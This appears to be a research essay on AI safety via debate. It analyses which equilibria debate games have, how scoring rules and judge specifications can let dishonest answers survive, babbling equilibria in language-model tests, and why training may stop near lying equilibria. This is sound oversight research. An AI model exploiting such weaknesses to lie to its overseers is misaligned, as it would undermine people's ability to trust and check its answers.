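Demski also proposed a different scoring rule, in which a player gains 1 point for a rebuttal that seems decisive and the player whose claim it rebuts loses 2. A player who concedes loses no further points. Each successful rebuttal lowers the combined score by 1, so the game is not zero-sum.

He wanted a player with no honest reply left to concede instead of lying. Suppose the debate has a probability $e$ of ending immediately after a lie, and that otherwise the opponent rebuts it. The liar's expected score from these two moves is

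$$1 - 2(1-e) = 2e - 1,$$

which is negative if $e$ is below one half. If the penalty were 1 point, as in a zero-sum game, the expected score would be $1 - (1-e) = e$. A lie would then always be better than conceding, because the liar might get the last word.

Shah replied that the larger penalty can also silence an honest player. Suppose Alice opens with a lie. Bob can rebut it honestly, but Alice has a probability $r$ of answering with another convincing lie. Bob's expected score from rebutting is $1 - 2r$, so if $r$ is above one half he does better to concede, and the original lie stands. Demski accepted that this was "really bad". In a zero-sum debate, Bob would have an incentive to continue.

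Demski quotes another reason to keep the game zero-sum, from Vojtěch Kovařík. Suppose a debater notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the other's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will mention the flaw if confusion leads to a draw, but will do better to keep quiet if confusion means that both debaters lose.

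They also disagreed about whether a zero-sum debate needs a liar. Demski assumed that one player has to be dishonest, because they can't both win. But Irving and colleagues let both debaters give the same answer, and Shah expected both to be honest if they answer simultaneously. Demski accepted that players would rather draw than give a worse answer and lose. If one answer beats all the others, naming it is the best either debater can do, even though they will then draw.

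Demski later added a note to the essay, conceding that he had given little argument for abandoning zero-sum scoring. I think Shah's argument is stronger, though Demski was right that honesty may be only a weak equilibrium. When every claim has a convincing rebuttal, a player in a zero-sum debate may score the same whether or not it is honest.

### An even or odd number of debaters

Sornwanee's game, in which two debaters tell the truth and three lie, also gives an answer that depends on something other than the question. The result depends on two small numbers. In each round, a debater's evidence adds 1 to the score of a false answer or $1+\lambda$ to the score of the true one. A debater's payoff is

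$$I + \epsilon\, U,$$

where $I$ is 1 if the human picks that debater and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is 1 if the human ends up with the true answer and 0 otherwise. The earlier example had a positive $\lambda$ and a negative $\epsilon$. Sornwanee also proves that the pattern reverses if both signs change. The same reasoning covers the remaining two cases, which the preprint doesn't discuss:

| | Debaters slightly prefer the human to be right ($\epsilon > 0$) | Debaters slightly prefer the human to be wrong ($\epsilon < 0$) |
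|---|---|---|
| Evidence slightly favours the truth ($\lambda > 0$) | All tell the truth | All tell the truth if their number is even, and all lie if it is odd |
| Evidence slightly favours the false answer ($\lambda < 0$) | All lie if their number is even, and all tell the truth if it is odd | All lie |

So the number of debaters matters only when $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$ have opposite signs. An even number of debaters can tie, in which case $\lambda$ decides, while the preference $\epsilon$ decides when the number is odd because no tie is possible.

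The proof is sound, apart from a small omission. For positive $\lambda$, negative $\epsilon$ and an odd number of debaters, it uses the same backward induction as the earlier example with three debaters.

Suppose one of four debaters has told the truth and two have lied. The last debater then has a 1/3 chance of being picked if they lie and a 1/2 chance if they tell the truth, because the truth wins ties. The difference of 1/6 is larger than $|\epsilon|$, which the theorem requires to be less than 1/16. The written proof omits the case where an earlier debater can face the same choice, but the same comparison settles it.

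The assumptions are much more restrictive. The human takes all evidence at face value and can't choose an answer that no debater gave. Otherwise, a human who understood the game could reject the unanimous answer of three such debaters. The debate must also be long enough for the small advantage $\lambda$ to overcome the human's initial opinion. If the human starts 90% confident in one answer and $\lambda$ is 0.01, the theorem requires 220 rounds.

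The result also depends on the solution concept. Suppose three debaters all plan to tell the truth whatever the others do. A lone liar would lose the vote two to one and give up a one-third chance of being picked, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Four debaters who all plan to lie are in a Nash equilibrium for the same reason. Subgame perfection excludes both cases, because later debaters would change their answers if an earlier one departed from the plan. With three debaters, both answers are possible in Nash equilibrium, but only the false one is possible in subgame perfect equilibrium.

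### Babbling equilibria

A game can also have an equilibrium in which nobody communicates anything. Game theorists call messages cheap talk if sending them doesn't itself change the sender's payoff and the receiver can't verify them. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) used it to test language models.

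A sender sees a number $\omega$, drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, and sends a message. The receiver then chooses a number. The receiver wants it to be as close as possible to $\omega$, but the sender wants it to be close to $\omega + b$. The sender can't credibly report $\omega$ exactly, because if the receiver believed the report, the sender would exaggerate. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of $N$ intervals contains $\omega$, and the receiver chooses the midpoint of that interval. Each interval is $4b$ longer than the one before, so the shortest has length

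$$\ell_1 = \frac{1 - 2bN(N-1)}{N},$$

and the equilibrium exists if this is positive.

With $b = 0.12$, there can be two intervals, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1. The receiver chooses 0.13 or 0.63. If $\omega$ is 0.26, the sender wants the receiver to choose 0.38, which is halfway between those two choices, so the sender has no reason to prefer either message. Three intervals are impossible because $\ell_1$ would be negative.

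With $N = 1$, the length is 1 whatever $b$ is, so this equilibrium always exists. The receiver ignores the messages and always chooses 0.5. The sender then has no reason to make the messages informative, and since they aren't informative, the receiver is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and the verifier that ignores its prover is in the same kind of equilibrium.

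Both players do better with two intervals than with babbling. With $b = 0.12$, the receiver's average squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.035. The sender's average loss falls by the same amount, because it is $b^2$ higher than the receiver's in both cases. But neither player can gain by deviating from the babbling equilibrium unless the other does too.

In ordinary debate, the judge's rule is fixed before play, so the judge can't respond to uninformative statements by ignoring the debaters. The problem returns if the judge is a player who adapts to the debaters. This is a good reason to let such a judge commit to a rule first, as the verifier does in the best versions of the prover-verifier game.

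The language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested usually reported a number close to $\omega + b$ instead of babbling, so a receiver could recover $\omega$ by subtracting $b$. With $b = 0.12$, their messages contained on average about 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows, excluding one of the eight models, which often failed to follow the required format. When the researchers told the models how many intervals to use, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the conditions. They could evidently work out the equilibrium, but they didn't play it without that hint.

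### Choosing among equilibria

The safest way to deal with several equilibria is to prove that they all give the same answer, so that nobody has to choose among them. Irving and colleagues state their hope for debate as a claim about all Nash equilibria, and Kovařík and Carey's definition of truth promotion also requires the truth in every equilibrium.

Another remedy is to use a stronger solution concept. Change the first table so that Bali only ties with Alaska:

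| Alice's answer | Bob says Hawaii | Bob says Bali | Bob says Alaska |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Bali | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Alaska | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Hawaii is now a dominant strategy, because no other answer does better against anything the other debater says, and Hawaii does strictly better than Bali when the other debater says Alaska. But if both debaters say Bali, neither gains by switching, so both saying Bali is still a Nash equilibrium. A definition based on dominant strategies therefore gives only Hawaii, while one based on Nash equilibrium also allows Bali. We can check dominance from the payoffs alone, without assuming that Hawaii is correct. But many games have no dominant strategy, and even Li and colleagues' protocol has one only when a stable argument exists.

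Brandl and Brandt try to derive equilibrium play from weaker assumptions. They impose two conditions on which actions are plausible for each player. All of a player's plausible actions must be best responses to the same belief about the opponent, and plausible actions must stay plausible when the players discard implausible ones. In almost every zero-sum game, the only actions that meet both conditions are those played with positive probability in equilibrium. The conditions don't determine the probabilities, so in a tournament with a cycle they give a set of answers but no lottery over them. That set could be taken as the definition of the acceptable answers.

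This doesn't work as well outside zero-sum games. Brandl and Brandt describe a two-player game in which each player gets 2 if both choose the first action, 1 if both choose the second, and 0 if they choose differently. It has three equilibria, one for each action and one in which both players choose at random, and the conditions allow all three. Which one the players settle on is "a matter of convention". In another of their examples, no selection meets both conditions, even though the game as a whole has only one Nash equilibrium.

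A rule that selects the equilibrium with the highest payoffs would give the first action in that game and rule out babbling when $b$ is 0.12. It doesn't help in the consensus game, where agreeing on Nairobi gives the same payoff as agreeing on Honolulu and only the model's initial policies favour one of them. A rule that selects the honest equilibrium would need a definition of honesty that doesn't refer to correct answers.

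On the tracking reading, designers can choose a rule because it gives the right results on questions with known answers, but on the constitutive reading that reason comes from outside the game, as it did in the choice between two debaters and three. Someone who holds the constitutive reading and adopts subgame perfection because it best describes rational play therefore has to accept the false answer that Sornwanee's three debaters give.

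## Whether the definition moves vagueness into the judge

One objection to defining correct answers by equilibria is that the definition only moves the vagueness from the question to the judge. A debate has an equilibrium only once someone has specified how the judge would rule on every possible exchange. People specify judges in ordinary words such as "true", "useful" and "reasonable", which are about as vague as "correct".

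The first premise is hard to dispute. In the debate about primes below 32, changing the judge's verdict on 27 changed the equilibrium answer from 11 to 12. Whether the second premise is true depends on what the designers of debate tell judges to do.

### The most useful true thing

Irving and colleagues note that a human judge needs instructions in ordinary language, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." On the constitutive reading, this instruction is circular. Suppose "27 is not prime" is true because it wins under best play. It wins if the judge finds it the most useful true thing anyone said. But to decide that, the judge has to know whether it is true, and therefore whether it wins under best play.

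Hintikka's definition avoids this kind of circularity by applying "true" only to atomic sentences, but a debate judge may have to apply the word to the debaters' original answers. The circularity disappears if "true" has its ordinary meaning, independent of the game, but that is the tracking reading, under which the game no longer defines what is true.

The instruction also doesn't determine who wins when one debater says something certain but barely useful and the other says something very useful that is only probably true. It conflicts with another ruling in the same paper, too. If Hawaii is the best destination, a debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through has said the most useful true thing, but Irving and colleagues want that debater to lose.

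They also say the judge should punish misleading statements that the opponent exposes, even if the debate's result then doesn't answer the original question. A single exposed flaw should make a debater lose, however convincing their other points are. But if an argument combines many weak pieces of evidence, the debaters may have to state their confidence in each piece, and the opponent can then attack a weak piece only if the debater overstated their confidence in it.

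The judge should also reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. For example, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To beat her, Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets in some incomparable way. If the judge accepts such claims too easily, "nobody can know" wins every debate, but if the judge never accepts them, a guess wins even when nobody can know. The equilibrium answer to a hard question therefore depends on how much justification the judge demands for claims of ignorance, and Irving and colleagues say that we could only partly measure whether the judge demands the right amount.

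### Proposed rules for judging

In *How should AI debate be judged?*, Demski (2020) asked for a rule that makes honesty the equilibrium, gives useful feedback during training, and is simple enough for a person to follow throughout. Only the first requirement is essential for a definition. In his test case, the debaters have to add up a long list of numbers for a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. In the ideal debate, they keep halving the list, as in the debate about primes, until the judge can check a single sum.

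The most natural rule is for the judge to say honestly which answer it thinks is right. Suppose the true total is 91, and the first debater says that the halves come to 50 and 41. A judge who distrusts the debaters learns nothing from this, because the few sums the judge can check don't settle the total. If the judge instead trusts the first debater because it tells the truth in equilibrium, the judge will dismiss the second debater's accusations, so the first can safely say 92. Demski says moderate trust might work but doesn't see an argument that it would.

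An honest judge's opinion depends on how the debaters are likely to play, and their best play depends on the judge's opinion. This circularity is a problem for the definition as well as for training, because we can't treat the judge as a fixed function $H$ and then work out the equilibrium. The judge becomes another player, as in a prover-verifier game.

Demski considers two other rules. Under the first, which resembles the scoring of high-school debates, a statement stands unless someone refutes it, and a refutation stands unless someone refutes that. He rejects this rule because it rewards whoever has the last word. Under the second rule, a debater loses by being the first to say something the judge recognises as false, and the opponent's arguments help the judge recognise it. If neither debater makes such a statement, the judge gives an honest opinion.

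The second rule gives debaters a reason to say as little as possible. In Demski's parody of such a debate, one AI says that the list's total is 92 and refuses to explain. The other says 91 and gives the total for each half. The first replies that the judge should trust it because the first speaker can always choose the true answer. The first AI wins, since splitting the list would only have given its opponent more statements to attack.

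Paul Christiano answered that the judge's inference should depend on how much of the debate is left. If no steps are left, the judge makes a best guess. If $N+1$ steps are left and nobody challenges a statement, the judge assumes that its author could have defended it in a debate of $N$ steps. If the debaters disagree about a sub-claim, they debate only that, with one step fewer, and the judge ignores the original dispute. OpenAI's experiments at the end of 2019 used this last rule. Under Christiano's proposal, a debater who supports an answer beats one who neither supports their own nor challenges the other's, so a debater can no longer win by refusing to explain.

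Christiano acknowledged that this proposal doesn't settle how much the judge should infer from the fact that a statement can survive a debate of a given length, and that "we need to answer this question to make the debate fully specified". He didn't think the lack of a precise answer was holding the research back. That is reasonable for a training method, which researchers can improve as they go, but a definition that leaves this question open doesn't yet have an equilibrium.

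Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, defended the honest judge, arguing that if the question is yes or no and the rules assign the debaters opposite sides, the judge has no reason to expect the first speaker to be the honest one. Demski agreed that this greatly reduced his concerns, though one debater now has to argue for a false answer, so there is no equilibrium in which both are truthful. Kosoy also proposed that, when debaters choose their own answers, the judge should state a probability $p_1$ that the first answer is correct and $p_2$ that the second is. The first debater would receive $p_1 - p_2$ and the second $p_2 - p_1$.

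Kosoy was thinking of answers that someone can fully explain to a person, whereas Christiano's proposal also covers arguments too large for that. If the judge can follow the whole argument, the only rule we need may be that the judge gives an honest opinion. For larger arguments, the judge also needs a rule about when to trust claims that nobody has checked.

### Hart's scorer

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart dealt with a similar problem in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Some sceptics about legal rules held that the law is whatever the courts say it is. Hart compared courts to the official scorer of a game. In an ordinary game, the scorer's ruling is final, but the scorer is applying a scoring rule and can apply it wrongly. Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer decides. That scorer can't make a mistake,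 but also has no rule to guide the decision, so an instruction to record the correct score wouldn't help.

A debate judge told to reward truth is like an ordinary scorer, whose verdict the players have to accept even though it can be wrong. On the constitutive reading, the judge's verdicts determine what is correct, as in the game of "scorer's discretion". The same is true of the human-judgment oracle in the theory of debate, whose verdicts on simple questions are right by definition.

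Scorer's discretion is arbitrary, but it need not be vague, because the players can work out their best strategies if the scorer would give a definite score in every situation. So we could answer the vagueness objection by defining the judge's verdicts as whatever a certain person would say. This may make the definition exact, but it gives us no reason to call the results correct. Giving the judge a standard to apply would provide such a reason, but the definition would then be only as precise as the standard.

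Hart thought that courts fall between these extremes. According to *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, he accepted that judges have some discretion and denied only that it amounts to scorer's discretion. Shaw's *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* analyses a 1956 essay in which Hart described discretion as reasoned and constrained, midway between arbitrary choice and applying a determinate rule. Hart's example is a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but a judge has to use discretion to decide whether it covers a bicycle.

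Hart's chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* explains that law depends on a widespread capacity to recognise particular things as instances of general words. This capacity makes clear cases possible, and a debate judge can rely on it too. Most people would agree that a debater caught inventing a quotation hasn't told the truth, even if they can't define truth. They might disagree about a debater whose statements are all accurate but leave a misleading impression.

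Hart's critic Lon Fuller doubted that words alone settle even the clear cases. He imagined a group that wants to put a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that, for Fuller, we can't tell whether a rule applies without knowing its purpose. Similarly, whether a statement about Bali is useful depends on what the person wants from a vacation. But the purpose of debate as a whole is to find correct answers. Someone who holds the constitutive reading can't use that purpose to interpret the judge's instructions, because the game is supposed to define which answers are correct.

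### What a full specification has to include

Even a precisely worded instruction leaves other features of the judge unspecified. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion instead of by its logic. They list possible remedies and cite psychological studies of several. Each remedy would also change the judge, and so might change the equilibrium.

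| Choice | Possible settings | How it could affect the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | One person, or a majority of several | Cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predict belief bias |
| Instructions | Ask what the judge believes, or what the judge knows | Wording that stresses knowledge can raise scores on science tests |
| Time | Minutes, or weeks | Some studies found that time pressure affects belief bias, but another didn't |
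| Information | The debate alone, or the source material too | The judge may know something that exposes a lie |
| Prior beliefs | Neutral, or strongly in favour of one answer | The same arguments can leave two judges on opposite sides |

The judge's own knowledge can matter even when the designers don't treat it as part of the method. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show simple oversight methods working. They found that the human evaluators knew things the models didn't, which probably contributed to the good results. They add that this advantage shrinks as models improve. The same instructions could therefore produce a different game when the judge knows less than the debaters about everything relevant.

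The judge's memory matters too. Irving and colleagues imagine a 100-statement debate whose judge can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory, such a judge can still settle every PSPACE question if the statements are long enough, just as an amateur can check a game of Go move by move and count the final score. But they suspect that real people would make more mistakes judging this way.

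One could try to avoid written instructions by training the judge. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023), the debaters learn what convinces the judge, while the judge learns which norms lead to accurate decisions. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes human judges who get feedback on whether their verdicts are right and who should have all the resources "that might reasonably be made available" to them.

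Hart also compared stating a rule with giving an example. A father can tell his son that men and boys must take off their hats in church, or he can take off his own and tell the boy to do likewise. The example avoids the vagueness of words, but the boy still has to work out whether it matters which hand he uses. A judge who learns from examples likewise has to extend them to new cases, and someone must already know the right answers in the examples. Training therefore still requires a standard, though a less explicit one.

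### Two judges, two answers

None of these choices is a problem once someone has made it, because every fixed rule $H$ gives exactly one answer to every yes-or-no question. But reasonable people could choose different judges.

Suppose two judges hear the same evidence, which doubles the odds of yes. One starts at even odds and ends up giving yes a probability of 2/3. The other starts out thinking no is four times as likely as yes and ends up at 1/3. Both reason perfectly and have definite opinions, but the debater arguing for yes wins before the first judge and loses before the second. If neither starting belief was unreasonable, the game alone doesn't determine which result defines the correct answer.

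Irving and colleagues suggest that a majority of several randomly chosen judges may be better than one. But "a majority" can mean two different things. Suppose Alice claims that a plan is both safe and affordable, Bob chooses which half to dispute, and three judges have these opinions:

| Judge | Safe? | Affordable? | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
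| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the three judges sit together and vote on the half that Bob disputes, Alice wins two to one whichever half he picks. If each judge holds a separate debate, Bob disputes affordability before the second judge and safety before the third. He wins both, so Alice loses two to one overall. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. Each judge's opinions are clear and consistent, but the equilibrium answer depends on whether the judges vote together or hold separate debates.

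We could instead accept an answer as correct only if it wins before every reasonable judge, and say that the question has no answer if reasonable judges differ. Some philosophers treat vague words in a similar way, and say that a man is definitely bald if he counts as bald under every acceptable way of making the word precise. This works well for whether 27 is prime, because any judge who can divide by 3 gives the same verdict, so we don't need an exact list of reasonable judges. But when some plausible judges differ on a question, we have to know which of them are reasonable, so the definition is still vague, though for fewer questions.

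### Reducing hard questions to easy ones

Another reply is that if the judge has to answer only simple questions, the instructions have to be clear only for those. This relies on the main attraction of debate. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the idea behind methods like debate as reducing hard problems to easier ones on which we can rely on human judgment.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729, and the argument narrows to one inference about "free functors", "forgetful functors" and "left adjoints". Both debaters accept that the free functor in question is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. The judge can see that this free functor must then be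 unique, without knowing what the terms mean. If Alice denies this, she loses. She can't then look for an earlier error, because she claimed that this was the first one.

The judge doesn't need a definition of "functor", because the inference is valid whatever the word means. But other debates end in simple questions that are still vague, so it matters how many doubtful verdicts could be reversed without changing the answer.

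#### How many verdicts an answer can survive

Suppose an answer is yes if most of 99 sub-claims are true, as in Li and colleagues' example of the 99 papers, and the judge considers 66 of them true. If we reverse 16 of those 66 verdicts, the answer stays yes because 50 is still a majority, but reversing 17 changes it to no. If a yes instead requires all 99 sub-claims to be true, and the judge accepts all of them, reversing one verdict changes the answer. Fractional block sensitivity measures this kind of fragility.

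The difference is large if the doubtful verdicts are independent. If each of the 99 verdicts has a 5% chance of going the other way before another reasonable judge, the majority answer changes less than once in ten million cases. An answer that depends on all 99 sub-claims stays the same only 0.6% of the time, since $0.95^{99} \approx 0.006$. For questions decided by majority, reduction does remove most of the vagueness.

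Verdicts are often related, though. Suppose each sub-claim is that a particular published study supports some conclusion. There are 99 studies, and 20 of the 66 favourable ones are very small. A judge who accepts small studies as support counts 66 and answers yes, while a judge who doesn't counts 46 and answers no. Sixteen verdicts could have changed separately without changing the answer, but one disagreement about the word "support" reverses 20 at once.

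*Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes the related criticism that debate and similar methods may fail on tasks without clear standards, because they have no good way to combine pieces of correlated evidence. One debater can summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the parts combine by something as simple as addition, but Irving and colleagues were already unsure in 2018 whether it works in general.

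Deeper trees have another weakness. Suppose each of the 99 sub-claims depends on a majority of 99 smaller ones, and whenever a claim is true, 66 of the claims below it are true. To overturn the answer, someone has to overturn 17 sub-claims, and overturning each of those requires overturning 17 of the smaller claims below it.

| Levels | Verdicts at the bottom | Reversals that can overturn the answer | Share of all verdicts |
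|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 17 | 17% |
| 2 | 9,801 | 289 | 2.9% |
| 3 | 970,299 | 4,913 | 0.5% |

Each level has more reversals than the one before, but they make up a smaller share of all the verdicts. A vague word that affects 0.5% of the simplest questions can change the answer at the top if those questions are in the worst places.

#### Questions that stay vague

Reducing a question to a smaller one doesn't always make it clearer. Kovařík and Carey describe debate as a way to answer "a vague and complex question". Their examples include systems of equations, Go positions, the choice of a restaurant, and the social benefits of two immigration policies. A debate about equations can end with one line of arithmetic, and a Go match ends with a count of the score.

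A debate about whether an immigration policy is socially beneficial might narrow to whether a certain gain for one group outweighs a certain loss for another. That question is simple enough for a judge to answer, but "socially beneficial" is no clearer for two groups than for the whole policy, so the judge still has to decide what it means.

### Designing the rule to limit error

The designers could also choose the judging rule by the results it produces instead of trying to put a vague standard into words. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Alexander Heckett and Vincent Conitzer analyze how well this can work when each debater can use only arguments that the facts support.

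The model starts with a list of possible scenarios and the judge's probability for each. The scenario determines which arguments each debater can make and which debater the judge would like to win. The judge doesn't know the scenario but commits publicly to a rule that gives each debater a chance of winning for every pair of arguments. In the version where the two debaters look alike beforehand, the rule's error is the probability that the wrong one wins when both play as well as possible.

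For example, a politician wants to know whether rises in the minimum wage tend to go with higher or lower productivity. There have been 40 such rises; 32 support one side and 8 support the other. The politician knows these numbers but not which side has the 32. Two economists know all the cases, and each submits four that support their own side. The politician has time to check only the eight submitted cases. Both economists can find four, so the politician can't tell from the examples alone which side has the 32.

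The politician can still find out which side has more examples by adding a requirement that has nothing to do with wages, such as that the country's name have seven letters. The economist with more examples is more likely to have one that qualifies. If a tenth of all cases meet the requirement, the economist with 32 cases has a 97% chance of having at least one that does, and the economist with 8 has a 57% chance.

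Heckett and Conitzer turn this into a much more accurate rule. The stronger side can choose its four examples in 35,960 ways and the weaker side in only 70. Before the debate, the politician randomly highlights about 0.45% of all possible submissions for each side. A highlighted submission beats one that isn't highlighted. For each pair of highlighted submissions, the politician tosses a coin in advance to decide the winner. If neither submission is highlighted, a coin toss during the debate decides. The stronger side has about 162 highlighted submissions on average, and the weaker side usually has none. If the weaker side has one, the stronger side almost certainly has one that beats it. On average, a rule drawn this way picks the wrong side at most 0.0035% of the time.

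This rule assumes that each economist knows which cases the other can use. If they don't, the politician can publish a random ranking of all possible submissions and let the higher-ranked one win. If the right side has $m$ possible submissions and the wrong side $n$, the average error is

$$\frac{n}{m+n}.$$

In this example, that is 70 out of 36,030, or about 0.2%. Heckett and Conitzer also prove that no method can do much better in general without this shared knowledge. For any $m$ and $n$ with $m \ge n$, there is a debate in which every rule has an error of at least $n/2m$. When the debaters know each other's arguments, the lowest possible error falls faster than any power of $n/m$.

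These rules contain no vague words, and the economists can work out exactly how to play. The rules also show that a good judging rule doesn't have to look like a description of good reasoning. Including chance can even reduce a rule's error. In one of Heckett and Conitzer's examples, a rule that sometimes picks the winner at random has an error of 5%, while every rule that never does so has an error of at least 5.6%.

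The model defines error by which side the judge wants to win in each scenario, so it needs an independent standard before anyone can choose a rule. It also assumes that people can measure productivity objectively and that the politician can confirm whether each case supports the side that submitted it. If two politicians disagreed about what counts as higher productivity, they would be playing different games. Accuracy also depends heavily on how the cases split. If they split 22 to 18 instead of 32 to 8, the random ranking would pick the wrong side 29% of the time.

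A good rule can also be hard to find. Calculating a given rule's error takes time polynomial in the size of the game's description, but deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. The description can also be enormous. The politician recognises 200 historical periods, which gives each economist about 65 million conceivable submissions, and a complete rule has to cover every pair of them. Heckett and Conitzer leave open how to handle debates too large to write out, which include any debate in ordinary language.

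#### Judges who share a mistake

Their model doesn't cover a judge who misjudges the evidence itself. Hilton and Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, consider this problem. They start with a procedure $M$ that would be too expensive to run in full and that consults people on simple questions. As in doubly-efficient debate, the human oracle $H$ can answer at random:

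$$H : X \to \Delta Y,$$

where $X$ is the set of questions and $\Delta Y$ is the set of probability distributions over the possible answers $Y$. The assumption behind debate is then that $M(H)$, the result of running the whole procedure with these people, is safe. As Hilton and Irving explain, this covers both random and systematic human error.

$M$ can reduce random error by asking more people. If each person independently has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, a majority of 101 people is right about 98% of the time. But if some misconception lowers that chance to 40%, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, and asking more people makes a wrong answer more likely.

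Hilton and Irving discuss protocols that tolerate errors on a small fraction $\epsilon$ of questions, even if nobody knows which ones. They describe this as only a partial remedy and ask which distribution of questions the fraction should refer to. The distribution matters because a small error rate on typical questions gives no protection if debaters can choose the question. With the judge who mistakes 27 for a prime, a dishonest debater can lead every debate to that number.

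This work also relies on the tracking reading, because a systematic human error counts as an error only by a standard other than what people say. In scorer's discretion, a misconception that everyone shares would be part of the scoring.

### Two meanings of "correct"

The independent standard is not easy to state either. In the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Rohin Shah offered two definitions of a correct answer. One is the answer we would want an AI system to give if we knew everything it knows. The other is an accurate report of what people would justifiably believe after reflecting for a long time, which may differ from an accurate description of reality.

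The two definitions give different answers when the AI has information that it can't share in a form people can check. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin. Suppose only the AI saw the coin land heads. If we knew what the AI knows, we would want it to say heads. But people who reflected for years without seeing the coin could justifiably believe only that heads and tails were equally likely.

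Demski objected that using "correct" in this way hides too much and makes it easy to confuse different ideas. He had never claimed that his version of debate could answer every question correctly in Shah's sense. He wanted it to avoid mistakes, which is a more modest aim than giving the best answer the available information allows. He also distinguished two narrower meanings. An answer might be correct if an honest argument for it gives a person enough information to be convinced, or if HCH, the tree of people consulting copies of themselves, would give it. These four meanings give different results even in simple cases:

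| Meaning of "correct" | A coin that only the AI saw land heads | The sum of a list too long for one person to add |
|---|---|---|
| What we would want the AI to say if we knew what it knows | Heads | The true total |
| What people would justifiably believe after long reflection | An even chance | The true total, given enough time |
| What HCH would answer | An even chance | The true total, if the tree is large enough |
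| What an honest argument can convince a person of | An even chance | Possibly no answer |

In his essay, Demski notes that HCH could serve as a standard for very good answers, and that a proof that debate approximates HCH would then give some assurance about what debate achieves. But he is unsure about this standard. He also argues that an answer can be correct by it and still lose in his version of debate. For example, HCH might solve a long calculation whose answer no debater could explain well enough to convince the judge.

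Shah later realised that for much of the discussion he had been using a different definition, in which an answer is honest if the arguments for it eventually reach a point where nobody can rebut them. He still found this useful for theory but agreed that it didn't describe real debates. Demski had more or less accepted it as a definition of honesty, but not of correctness. Even as a definition of honesty, it needs a judge, because a rebuttal in Demski's sense is an explanation that convinces a person, and people differ in what convinces them.

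## Whether trained systems reach the equilibrium

Even if someone settles everything about the judge, so that each question has an equilibrium answer, people may have no way to find that answer. Zermelo defined a won chess position exactly, but he still didn't know whether White can force a win from the start of the game. Similarly, if nobody can compute the equilibrium of a debate about a large code change, nobody can tell whether the definition makes "this change has no bugs" correct.

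The game is too large to search exhaustively. If the debaters make six statements in total and choose each from only 1,000 possibilities, there are $10^{18}$ possible debates. In practice, people would have to train models to play the game and treat the models' answers as evidence of the equilibrium. That evidence is only as good as the training, and even play close to the equilibrium may give a different answer than equilibrium play would.

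### Nearly optimal play

A pair of strategies $(a, b)$ is an approximate equilibrium, or $\epsilon$-equilibrium, if neither player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by departing from it alone. For every alternative $a'$ and $b'$,

$$u_A(a', b) - \epsilon \;\le\; u_A(a, b) \;\le\; u_A(a, b') + \epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon = 0$, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium. Irving and colleagues were already concerned in 2018 about play in the neighbourhood of the equilibrium, because a game with an honest equilibrium can have dishonest play very close to it. Suppose two debaters say whether 27 is prime, and the arguments confuse the judge so much that the true answer beats the false one only 51% of the time. Alice's chances of winning are then as follows:

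| Alice's answer | Bob says "not prime" | Bob says "prime" |
|---|---|---|
| Not prime | 50% | 51% |
| Prime | 49% | 50% |

"Not prime" is a dominant strategy and the only equilibrium answer. But both debaters saying "prime" is an $\epsilon$-equilibrium with $\epsilon = 0.01$, because neither can gain more than one percentage point by switching.

The danger depends on how clearly the truth wins. If the true answer beats the false one with probability $1/2 + m$, a debater who lies with probability $p$ gives up $pm$ compared with always telling the truth, whatever the opponent does. In an $\epsilon$-equilibrium, therefore,

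$$p \le \frac{\epsilon}{m}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a debater can lie at most 2% of the time if the truth always wins ($m = 0.5$), but there is no limit if the truth wins only 51% of the time.

Training a model on many questions creates another problem, because it rewards the average result. If true answers beat lies by one percentage point on a tenth of the questions, a model that lies on that entire tenth loses only 0.1 percentage points overall. We therefore can't tell from an almost perfect average which answers are the equilibrium ones.

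### Training that goes in circles

Irving and colleagues also worried that training might cycle. In the earlier vacation example, Hawaii beats Alaska, Alaska beats Bali and Bali beats Hawaii. If the debaters take turns switching to whatever beats the other's current answer, and Alice starts with Hawaii, then Bob switches to Bali, Alice to Alaska, Bob to Hawaii, and so on forever. In the long run each debater names every destination equally often, which matches the equilibrium lottery. But stopping the training at any point produces a model that always names the same destination, and which destination it names depends on when training stopped.

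Cycles are easy to miss because a model that plays a symmetric game against a copy of itself wins half the time whether or not it is improving. Researchers can look for cycles by playing the current model against earlier and later versions.

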